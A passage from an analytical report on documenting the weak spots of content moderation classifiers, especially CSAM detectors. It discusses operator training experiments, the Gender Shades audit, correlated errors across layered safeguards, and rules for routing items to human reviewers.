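Only the lessons on traffic lights produced a statistically significant gain over working with the AI without lessons. Lessons had no effect on the exam questions, and recommendations alone seemed to make people slightly worse. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons: the AI was 20 points better than the people, which left them little to add, and its written explanations often showed when its answers were uncertain.

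Everyone who worked with the AI, including those who received no lessons, first saw a summary card describing how accurate people and the AI were. This card is the part of the experiment most like a model card. On traffic lights, people who had the AI and the card but no lessons were no more accurate than people working alone. No group used the AI without the card, so the experiment doesn't show that the card was useless. The results do suggest that people get more from training on particular failures than from a document of general figures.

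How easily people can learn a classifier's weakness also depends on the pattern of its errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in which workers on an imaginary assembly line decided whether objects were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. A worker could accept it, gaining 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer for no reward. Nobody told the workers in which cases Marvin made mistakes, so they had to learn this from the results. Each version of the game had 25 workers.

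In the simplest version, Marvin was always wrong about one kind of object, such as small circles, and always right about everything else, and workers gradually learned this. They earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, and generally earned less when the objects had more features. They could still learn the rule when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of that kind, as long as it made no mistakes on other objects. But when it was wrong about 85% of that kind and 15% of everything else, the share of workers choosing the better action stayed near half throughout the game.

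Classifiers have weaknesses of this last kind. The invented classifier misses 40% of violations in its weak category and 10% of the rest, and OpenAI's classifier misses some abuse images in every racial group. People probably won't discover such a pattern through experience, especially in moderation, where nobody tells them what the classifier missed. This is a reason for providers to document the pattern, which they can measure in an afternoon if they have a labelled test set.

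The result has a weakness that Bansal and colleagues don't discuss. Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the weak category, so accepting its advice there earned an average of 3.4 cents and lost 2.4, for a net gain of 1 cent. A worker who pressed the button every time therefore gave up very little. Some workers who chose the worse action may have understood Marvin well enough and decided that the extra cent wasn't worth the risk.

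This research has advanced less than one might expect. In July 2026, the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still described research comparing different patterns of AI errors as scarce. The AI systems in the older experiments are obsolete, but that matters less because the experiments were mainly about people, and three of the four used scripted or simulated AI systems.

The larger problem is that the participants had to remember a warning and apply it to one item after another, whereas an operator can write a rule once, such as "send every video to a reviewer", and have software apply it to every video. The experiments therefore probably understate the value of telling operators about weak categories they can recognise. Reviewers who check flagged items one at a time, with the classifier's score in front of them, are much more like the participants.

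### Whether publicity gets weaknesses fixed

When operators can't recognise a weakness, the best remedy is usually a better model, which only the provider can supply. Rodriguez and colleagues expect publicity to help, and cite face analysis as a precedent.

The precedent is Gender Shades, a May 2017 audit by the researchers Buolamwini and Gebru. They used photographs of members of parliament to test software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, then published it in February 2018, naming the companies.

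All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. When the test was repeated in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies hadn't narrowed the gap by making their products worse for everyone else.

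The repeat audit also covered two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that being named in the first audit led the other companies to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's product in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph, since the original paper contained enough detail for anyone to build a similar test.

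There is less reason to expect the same from CSAM classifiers. Gender Shades named three competitors at once, so each had a reason not to be the last to improve. OpenAI is the only provider to have published its own figures, so public pressure falls only on the company that was open. Microsoft and IBM also attributed their improvements largely to better data. Companies can collect more photographs of faces fairly easily, though IBM was criticised for using people's pictures without consent. But OpenAI depends on other organisations for verified abuse images, so it can't simply collect more images of the children its classifier misses.

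It will also be harder to check whether OpenAI has made progress. After Gender Shades, IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while the outside repeat found 17.0%. IBM had counted only results in which its software was more than 99% confident. Outsiders could discover this because the test used legal photographs. If OpenAI reports next year that recall on images of Black children has risen to 80%, people will need to know whether it used the same threshold and images as before, and only a body such as NCMEC could lawfully repeat the test.

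Still, the speed of the response is encouraging. Three large companies greatly reduced a serious disparity within seven months of outsiders publishing it, and every customer benefited without having to add a safeguard. If publicity had even half that effect on CSAM classifiers, it could reduce the racial gap more than anything operators can do themselves.

### What most cards offer an operator

Very few model cards would support any of these responses. Fewer than one in five of the cards surveyed in *What's documented in AI?* had a limitations section, and only 27.2% of those sections discussed limitations of the model itself. The rest included disclaimers and remarks on the training data. So about one card in twenty contained information an operator could begin to act on. The evaluation sections tended to give a single score for a whole test set, which hides poor performance in individual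 categories.

The 100 most popular models did better, with limitations sections in 39% of their cards and evaluation sections in 47%. However, 89% of those limitations sections contained disclaimers, compared with 12% across all cards. The data are from October 2022, when the share of cards with a limitations section was falling. In the much smaller and more recent sample for *AI Transparency Atlas*, over 90% of cards covered evaluation metrics. Developers seem more willing to report how well a model performs than where it fails.

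The same team ran one of the few experiments on the effect of adding a proper model card. In November 2022 one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and each took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that hadn't received a card.

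In the second batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 47%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but the effect appeared only in the smaller batch and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

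The experiment gives no sign that fuller documentation drives users away, which a provider might fear if it were the first to publish. It isn't a strong test of that fear, because the new cards weren't lists of embarrassing error rates and most of the models were free. Documentation may matter more for operators that have no classifier. François and colleagues say organisations often give up on child-safety tools that they can't evaluate. If a card persuades such an organisation to adopt the invented classifier, the organisation catches 870 violations that it would otherwise have missed. An existing user that covered the whole weak category perfectly would catch 40 more. The main benefit of documenting a classifier could be that more operators use one, though nobody has tested this with moderation tools.

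### The missing measurement

Downloads, laboratory scores and retrained models are only indirect evidence on the main question, whether fewer children come to harm. No published study appears to have measured harm on a platform before and after its operator received documentation of a classifier's weaknesses. Claims that such documentation makes people safer or less safe therefore rest on reasoning and on evidence from other settings.

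Counting reports wouldn't be enough to show whether the documentation helps operators. ROOST points out that reports to hotlines may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse material stays the same, because the totals reflect detection and reporting. An operator that started sending its videos to reviewers would report more CSAM in the following months. The increase could mean that the documentation had worked, but growth in the amount of CSAM could produce the same increase.

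A better measure would count what the classifier let through. Some new abuse images reach investigators by other routes, and bodies such as NCMEC then add the images' fingerprints to shared lists. An operator that keeps fingerprints of past uploads could check how many copies it had accepted before an image was listed. Separate counts for the weak categories and for everything else could show whether misses in the weak categories fell after the operator learned of the weaknesses. The count would leave out images that nobody ever identified, but it wouldn't rise just because the operator was looking harder.

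Some operators would have to receive the documentation earlier than others to separate its effect from other changes over time. OpenAI's card is already public, so it can't be used for this. But most operators that use a classifier for novel CSAM use Thorn's or Google's, and neither company has published a card. Either could give its first card to half of its customers a few months before the rest and compare what the two halves missed.

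## Whether a second automated safeguard covers a known gap

A second automated safeguard closes less of a known gap the more often it misses the same items as the classifier, and providers rarely report how often that happens.

### Matching the safeguard to the weakness

| Safeguard | Weakness it suits | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Previously identified images that the classifier scores too low | Anything new |
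| Another classifier, trained on different data | A kind of content that was rare in the original training data | Content that is hard for both |
| Fixed rules | A category that software can recognise, such as video or a language | Categories that software can't recognise |
| Account and behaviour signals | Items that look harmless on their own, such as a single scam message | Accounts with no record of abuse |
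| A reasoning model for hard cases | Violations that depend on context, such as irony | Anything the classifier never passes on |
| Limits on a product feature | Gaps that no detector covers well | Misuse of other features |

Hash matching catches a listed image even when the classifier misses it. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) explain that hash matching suited CSAM because a fairly small stock of images, estimated at several hundred thousand, used to circulate repeatedly. Platforms also use it against terrorist material, for which a shared industry database held over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024. Hate speech varies too much for hashing, so platforms mostly rely on classifiers and user reports to find it.

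Generative AI makes hashing less useful for CSAM too, because each generated image can be new. In 2023 one viral meme led to NCMEC's first day with a million reports, which NCMEC could manage only because software grouped the copies together. A million different images would be much harder to handle. An operator whose classifier is weak on AI-generated images therefore can't expect much help from a hash list.

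Account signals are more likely to catch what a content classifier misses, because they use different information. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* describes systems that look for groups of accounts with similar posting patterns and language. One such system, built to find machine-written spam reviews, improved precision by 44% over earlier methods.

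Using a small classifier's scores to select which items a large reasoning model examines saves money, but it can leave the small classifier's weaknesses uncovered. If an abusive image gets a very low score, the system treats it as an easy case and doesn't send it to the large model. An operator that knows about a weak category should send everything in that category to the large model, regardless of score, if it can recognise the category and afford to do so.

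The large model may also make the same mistakes as the small one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with cheaper "decision models" on grading text against a rubric. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one decision model made confidently, and passing cases from one kind of model to the other brought only small gains.

Limits on a feature don't depend on detection. An operator could stop new accounts from sending videos privately until it has a reliable detector for video, but this would affect every new user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

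### Two ways to combine detectors

An operator with two detectors can block an item when either one flags it, or only when both do. If the detectors' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply under the first rule, because a violation gets through only when both miss it. Their recalls multiply under the second rule, because both must catch a violation to block it. The table applies each rule to the invented traffic of 1,000 violations and 999,000 permitted items, assuming independent errors and detectors that each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

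| | Recall | False positive rate | Permitted items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| Either may block | 99% | 1.99% | 19,880 | 5% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.01% | 100 | 89% |

Requiring both the original classifier and the added detector to flag the content makes sense before an automatic penalty such as a ban, because it nearly eliminates false positives. But it can't close a known gap, since it never catches anything the original classifier missed. To cover a gap, the operator has to let the added detector act alone and accept its false positives as well.

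Knowing where the gap is can greatly reduce the number of permitted items wrongly flagged. Suppose the operator adds one of these detectors to the hypothetical classifier, which misses 130 violations, 40 of them in its weak category. Running the detector on all traffic catches 117 of the 130 but wrongly flags about 9,900 more permitted items, or about 85 for each extra violation caught. Running it only on the weak category catches 36 of the 40 and wrongly flags about 200 more items, or between five and six for each extra violation caught.

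All of these figures assume independent errors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that people who recommend stacking safeguards around language models have assumed that the safeguards fail on different inputs, without measuring this for any pair. In the paper's own test, figures for separately measured layers implied a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the actual rate was 83%.

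### OpenAI's two layers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains some of the few public results that can be used to test the assumption. It covers an image generator with one check on the user's request and another on the finished picture. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited images, generated pictures from them, and counted how many of the violating pictures each check would have caught. It tested both the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws.

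| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed by both, if independent | About 20 | About 56 |

In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violating images and the prompt layer missed 156. If the errors were independent, both layers would have missed about 20 of the same images (87 × 156 ÷ 685). Both missed 27, about a third more. Equivalently, the prompt layer caught 77% of all the violating images but only 69% (60 of 87) of those the image layer had missed. The difference is modest, and chance alone would produce one this large about one time in twenty.

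In thinking mode, 58 violating images got past both layers, close to the 56 expected if the layers' misses were independent. That was 12.5% of the violating images, compared with 3.9% in instant mode, because each layer alone did much worse. The added layer caught less than half of the violating images, so the independence of its misses helped little.

OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a request for a prohibited image into a safe picture, and 6.7% of its test images broke the rules, compared with 22% in instant mode. As a result, the share of all test images that broke the rules and weren't blocked was nearly the same in both modes, at 0.8% and 0.9%. The training may also explain why the layers' recall fell. If it prevented the obvious violations, the remaining ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, adding one safeguard can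 lower the measured recall of another that works as well as before.

The results probably overstate how well the layers work. OpenAI wrote the prompts, and its own automated grader judged each image ten times to decide whether it broke the rules. If the grader and the image layer missed the same violation, the image counted as safe. This is a realistic concern, because Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, since it makes some of the same mistakes and marks them as correct.

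The test also used a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show how the layers would perform against people who adapt after being blocked. In thinking mode, OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once to collect enough violations, so the 464 images include repeated attempts at the same request. The card gives no false positive rates for the two layers. It also combines the results for violence, sexual content and every other category, so an operator can't tell from it whether the prompt layer covers a particular weakness in the image layer.

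### Why separately built detectors fail together

Software engineers studied this problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version's faults wouldn't matter. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the best-known test, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases each. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Still, groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version.

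Eckhardt and Lee explained the joint failures in 1985 with a simple model. Each input has a difficulty, which is the probability that a version written by a randomly chosen team will fail on it. Suppose two teams work separately, so that their versions fail independently on any given input. Over all inputs, the chance that both versions fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. If failures were also independent over all inputs, the chance would be the square alone. Variance is never negative, so joint failures can't be rarer than that, and they are more common whenever difficulty varies. When one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

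Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and therefore find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the result to pairs of detectors, in their case tools for spotting attacks on computer networks. For detectors A and B,

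chance that both miss = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same items. It is negative when B does best on the items that are hardest for A, and then both detectors miss fewer of the same items than if their misses were independent.

The table compares three classifiers that an operator might add to the invented classifier. The last column is calculated using separate miss rates for the weak category and the rest of the traffic, assuming that the added classifier's errors are independent of the invented classifier's within each.

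| Added classifier | It misses in the weak category (of 100) | It misses elsewhere (of 900) | Its overall recall | Missed by both, using overall recall | Missed by both, using recall by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the original | 40 | 90 | 87% | 17 | 25 |
| More accurate, with the same weak category | 40 | 60 | 90% | 13 | 22 |
| Strong where the original is weak | 4 | 126 | 87% | 17 | 14 |

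An operator that saw only overall recall would choose the 90% classifier and expect 13 joint misses, but would get 22. The complementary classifier has lower overall recall but leaves only 14 joint misses. The difference is larger in the weak category, where the 90% classifier leaves 16 violations undetected and the complementary one leaves about two. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair, and they recommend measuring detectors by category of attack instead of reporting an average.

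They also derive a limit on joint misses that doesn't assume independence. In each category, two detectors can't both miss more items than the better one misses alone. For the complementary classifier, this means at most 4 joint misses in the weak category and 90 elsewhere, or 94 in total, compared with 130 for the original classifier alone. For a classifier with the same strengths as the original, the limit stays at 130, because in the worst case it misses the same violations and adds nothing. An operator can therefore calculate a useful limit on two products' joint misses from their recall by category, even if no one has tested them together, provided both providers publish recall for the same categories and the figures hold for the operator's traffic.

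Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each system to be strong where the other is weak, rather than just making the systems different and hoping their weaknesses don't overlap. A team can only do this if it knows both systems' weaknesses, so tailored diversity is the clearest technical use for the kind of documentation that François and colleagues want.

### Evidence that designed differences help

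An experiment on railway signalling software gives some evidence that using different methods can help. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from 27 students who searched for faults by reading code and 36 who searched by running tests. The students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The table shows the average share of faults that one person, or two people working separately, would miss.

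| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In program 2, the mixed pair did better than it would have if the two methods missed faults independently, because they tended to miss different ones. In program 1, it did very slightly worse than independence would imply. In both programs, a mixed pair did better than two code readers, even though testers were less effective than readers on their own. Each group was weaker on a different type of fault. Readers missed 70% of faults involving the labels for train routes and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%.

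The result for program 2 depends on only eight faults, and the participants were students, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The experiment does show that complementary weaknesses can occur without anyone designing for them, and that a mixed pair can be the better choice even if the errors aren't negatively correlated.

The evidence for text moderation is less encouraging. All five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited had difficulty detecting implicit hate speech. On one dataset of such speech, Amazon's service missed 25.1% and Microsoft's missed 42.0%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 10.5%. The real figure is probably higher because both services rely on identity words.

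*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system for classifying tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Nine models voted on each tweet, and they differed in the language model used, how the team trained it and which classes of tweet it had seen. The team wanted models that made different errors, so it favoured groups whose scores rose and fell on different parts of the data. The system came first in all four tasks of the German competition.

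One idea was to train a specialist only on the rare harmful classes, so that the harmless majority couldn't dominate its training. This is close to building a backstop for a known weak category. The specialist was an option in two of the four tasks, but the winning combination used it in only one, grading hostility to the democratic order. A smaller version had flagged too much. The competition ranked complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the models making different errors and how much from good models and additional training data. Even with nine varied models, the winning score for classifying violent content was only 54.8 out of 100, on a measure that combines precision and recall and counts every class equally.

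### How often current models make the same mistakes

The second AI classifier an operator adds will increasingly be another large language model. Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models share many of their errors, even when different companies build them.

Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and in screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An operator could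 therefore buy two differently named products that make almost the same errors.

Other researchers estimate how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language models judge other systems' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) got a lower estimate, as its title suggests. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though some of that correlation probably comes from unexpected events, which surprise every forecaster.

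Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together, as the programs in the 1980s did. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recorded 429 cases in which at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

These studies are not about moderation, and their measures don't transfer directly. The only possible mistake on a violation is failing to flag it, so the relevant measure is how often one model errs on the items that the other gets wrong, not how often both choose the same wrong answer. Most of the studies also examine voting, which suffers more from shared errors than a rule that lets either model block content. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was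 right on 98.4% of the questions. A moderation system that blocks whatever any model flags can catch a violation that only one model recognizes, but it also blocks everything that any of the 15 flags by mistake.

Low recall is another reason to prefer that rule. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested models built to detect unsafe content and found that their average precision on social media content was 70%, but their average recall was only 48%. Two independent detectors with 48% recall would together catch 73% of unsafe content. But the models' performance varied widely between categories of risk, which the paper attributes partly to some risks being underrepresented in development. If different developers have neglected the same risks, adding another model will help least with those risks, where operators most need it.

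Research summarised by Help Net Security found that models trained mainly to follow instructions tend to flag too little abuse, while models trained further on human feedback tend to flag too much. Pairing one of each might catch more violations than pairing two models that flag too little, though the operator would have to check that the extra flags were mostly correct.

### What a provider would need to report

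To judge how well a backstop covers a gap, an operator needs its recall on the violations that the first classifier misses, not just its overall recall. The operator needs this figure for each weak category at stated thresholds. It also needs to know how many additional permitted items the backstop would flag.

OpenAI's CSAM classifier has 61.3% recall on abuse images tagged as showing Black children. An operator could run a second classifier on every photograph, without sorting any by race, but the benefit would depend on what share of the first classifier's misses the second one caught. Suppose the second also has 61.3% recall on these images. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, they would together catch 85%. If the second caught only 30% of what OpenAI's missed, they would catch 73%, and if it missed all the same images, they would still catch only 61.3%. Separate model cards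 from the two providers wouldn't show the operator which of these results to expect.

To find out whether the second classifier covers the first one's gap, someone would have to run both on the same verified images. For CSAM, a closed evaluation server is the obvious place, because neither provider would need to share its model with the other, and the body running the server could count the images that both miss. The test set would have to be larger than for a single classifier, because only the images that the first one misses are relevant. OpenAI's 69% figure for the prompt layer comes from only 87 images across all categories.

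An operator that runs both classifiers and has staff check what they flag can count the violations in its own traffic that only the added classifier caught. If it finds none after several months, the added classifier probably contributes little, or there was little for it to catch. The operator can't tell which, because the count leaves out violations that both classifiers missed.

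## Whether human review covers a known gap

Human reviewers can recognise violations that every automated safeguard has missed, but they see only what the operator's system sends them. Many systems send only flagged content, which excludes the violations the classifier missed. Few operators could pay people to review every unflagged item (989,140 in the invented example), so they need a rule for choosing which of these to send to reviewers.

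### Three routing rules

An operator can route items to human review based on the classifier's uncertainty, the item's known category, or a learned rule that compares the classifier's likely error with the reviewer's.

Routing by uncertainty sends people the items whose scores are near the threshold. The standard version is Chow's reject rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Let p be the classifier's estimate of the probability that an item breaks the rule, and c the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If the classifier picks the likelier answer, its chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The rule is therefore:

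send to a reviewer if min(p, 1 − p) > c

If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, everything scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 goes to a person.

This version treats a missed violation and a wrongful removal as equally bad, which few operators would. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of a cheap moderation model, assigns a penalty of 5 to a missed violation, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. If p is the probability that an item is a violation, the expected penalty is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it, so review has the lowest penalty when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. Because misses carry the larger penalty, reviewers see more of the items that the classifier rates as probably harmless than they would if both mistakes were weighted equally.

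Operators can route items to human reviewers by category, regardless of the classifier's score. If a model card lists video as a weakness, for example, the operator sends all videos to reviewers. This requires the weakness to be documented and the category to be one that software can recognise when an item arrives.

The objective for a learned rule comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Let r(x) be 1 if item x goes to a reviewer and 0 if the classifier decides. The rule should minimise:

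average over all items of [(1 − r(x)) × cost of the classifier's decision + r(x) × cost of the reviewer's decision]

If every wrong decision adds 1 to the loss and reviews add nothing, the best rule sends an item to the reviewer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it. If reviewers are never wrong and each review adds c to the loss, the best rule is Chow's rule. The learned rule is therefore most useful when reviewers have weaknesses too. For example, a reviewer who can't read Hungarian shouldn't get Hungarian comments, however unsure the classifier is about them.

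Mozannar and Sontag train such a rule by adding "send to a reviewer" to the classifier's possible answers. They tested it with simulated reviewers. On a standard image-recognition test with only 2,000 training images, their system got 70.1% right, against 62.3% for one that estimated the classifier's and the reviewer's confidence separately. The advantage was only half a percentage point, 92.9% against 92.4%, on a set of 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither.

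The training data are a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. The method needs examples with both a correct label and a reviewer's decision, including examples the classifier missed. An operator that has reviewed only flagged content has no missed examples, and for CSAM it can't lawfully collect them.

### Errors the classifier is confident about

Routing by uncertainty works only if the classifier's mistakes tend to have middling scores. Under Chow's rule, an abusive image that scores 0.01 counts as an easy case, so nobody reviews it.

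OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to its free moderation service, explains that the model can't assess images for sexual content involving minors and returns a score of 0 in that category when a developer sends an image without text. A routing system that used only scores would treat this as the safest possible result, and adjusting the range of scores sent to human review wouldn't help. The response also includes a field listing the types of input each score applies to, which is empty when the model hasn't assessed the image. An operator that has read the guide can check this field and send the image to a dedicated CSAM detector.

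Most weaknesses are partial, and the evidence on these comes from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). They took five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text on which models were known to do worse for some groups, and let each model abstain when its confidence was low. Average accuracy on the remaining items rose every time, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose much less or fell.

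In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, the model answered only the half of the items it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more, so the model was more often wrong about that group when it was more confident. On toxic comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. In all five datasets, the worst group contained a disproportionate number of confident mistakes.

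Jones and colleagues measured performance only on the items the model still decided. If reviewers correctly handled all the others, no group would end up with more mistakes than before. But the reviewers would help most in groups the model already served fairly well, and the remaining mistakes would be concentrated in the weak group. The models in the study are from 2020, and newer ones may have smaller gaps. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age, though, because a classifier that has learned a misleading cue will usually be confident when that cue is present.

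The paper's best remedy was to train the model to perform about equally well on every group, after which abstaining helped all of them. This training requires group labels, so only the provider can do it. The closest an operator can come is to learn from the documentation which groups or kinds of content the classifier handles poorly, then add a rule that routes them to human review.

A moderation system can be unfair even when its reviewers are fair. In Mozannar and Sontag's tweet experiment, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. They paired it with a simulated reviewer that was equally accurate on both groups of tweets and had a gap of only 3 points. When tweets were assigned to the classifier or the reviewer based on confidence, the combined system's gap was 44.9 points, about twice the classifier's own.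 Their learned rule for assigning tweets did not do significantly better on this measure. An operator therefore has to measure error rates for the whole system, because it can't infer them from separate figures for the classifier and the reviewers.

### Confidence and human disagreement

An operator might also want reviewers to see content that reasonable people disagree about, such as sarcasm. Yadav tested whether a commercial model's confidence can identify such content, using 142,658 comments from news sites. Several people had rated each comment, so the share who called it toxic shows how much they disagreed.

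The model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to how much raters disagreed (a correlation of −0.04). It was slightly worse than chance at identifying the quarter of comments that divided raters most, scoring 0.46 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic when only 30% of raters thought it was. Yadav warns that a model can be more confident about comments people disagree on, which hides those comments from reviewers. That is true of individual comments like this one, but confidence and disagreement were close to unrelated overall.

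Yadav got a much better signal by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and measuring how uncertain its answers were across them. This method scored 0.75, but fell to 0.52 on a hate speech dataset from another platform. It was unnecessary for models built to detect toxicity, because their ordinary confidence already followed human disagreement fairly well.

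Despite this, the cheap model's confidence worked better for reducing the total cost of mistakes and reviews than the six questions, which did about as well as choosing at random. Yadav attributes this result partly to luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that a score of 0.5 corresponded to a true rate of about 24%, which happened to be near the best threshold for the costs used in the test. An operator with different costs or a recalibrated model might not get the same result.

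Neither signal measures the classifier's errors in its weak category. The comments that people disagree about aren't necessarily the ones the classifier misses, and it can miss an abuse image that any person would recognize.

### Experiments on classifiers and moderators

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), by Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues at Google and its Jigsaw unit, compared two ways of choosing comments for human review. One sent reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which was common practice, and the other sent those with scores closest to 0.5. The team trained models on Wikipedia discussions and also tested them on comments from about 50 news sites. Roughly 2.5% of the news comments were toxic. Reviewers could check between 0.1% and 20% of all comments.

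They measured what they call review efficiency, which is the share of reviewed comments that the model would otherwise have got wrong. It gives a simple formula:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

If a model is 96% accurate and reviewers check 1% of comments, half of which the model had misclassified, the combined accuracy is 96.5%. Choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty rather than by toxicity score raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The whole system improved less, with its AUC rising by about 0.01 and its AUPRC by about 0.05.

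Reviewing the highest-scoring comments is a poor use of reviewers' time because the model is usually right about them. It also can't catch toxic comments that the model confidently scored low. The advantage of routing comments by uncertainty shrank as reviewers checked more of them. At high volumes, routing by toxicity score became more efficient, though the overall system still performed better with uncertainty routing.

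Kivlichan and colleagues simulated reviewers who never made a mistake, so their experiment tested the routing rule, not human moderators. They also warned that their models might make high-confidence errors on reclaimed slurs and replies that condemn abuse. Hartmann and colleagues later found that commercial services over-moderated both.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten keyword rules each for when a moderation system should trust a toxicity model. The system would report a comment if it contained one of the keywords and the model classified it as toxic. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments like those the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. One group in each half had no model and wrote rules that reported every comment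 containing a keyword.

The participants didn't receive the model's error rates, so they had to search for a word, read the results and judge whether the model was reliable, as an operator must when its provider has documented nothing. Even so, their rules achieved higher precision than the model alone on both sites. On Wikipedia they also beat the plain keyword rules. One useful keyword was "you", because the model could distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

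On Reddit, rules for trusting the model were no better than plain keyword rules. Participants who also saw a list of words the model relied on did worse, apparently because the list led them to choose common words that didn't reliably indicate abuse on Reddit. Explanations of the model's decisions helped people write rules faster but didn't improve the rules.

The experiment shows that people without moderation experience can identify where a model is reliable, at least on familiar content. It doesn't show that they can find what the model misses. The system ignored every comment outside the rules, and Lai and colleagues measured precision and coverage but not recall, arguing that volunteer moderators have too little time to catch everything. Their reason is realistic, since moderators of a real Reddit community asked them to shut down a version of the model because it produced too many false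 alarms.

### What the reviews would cost

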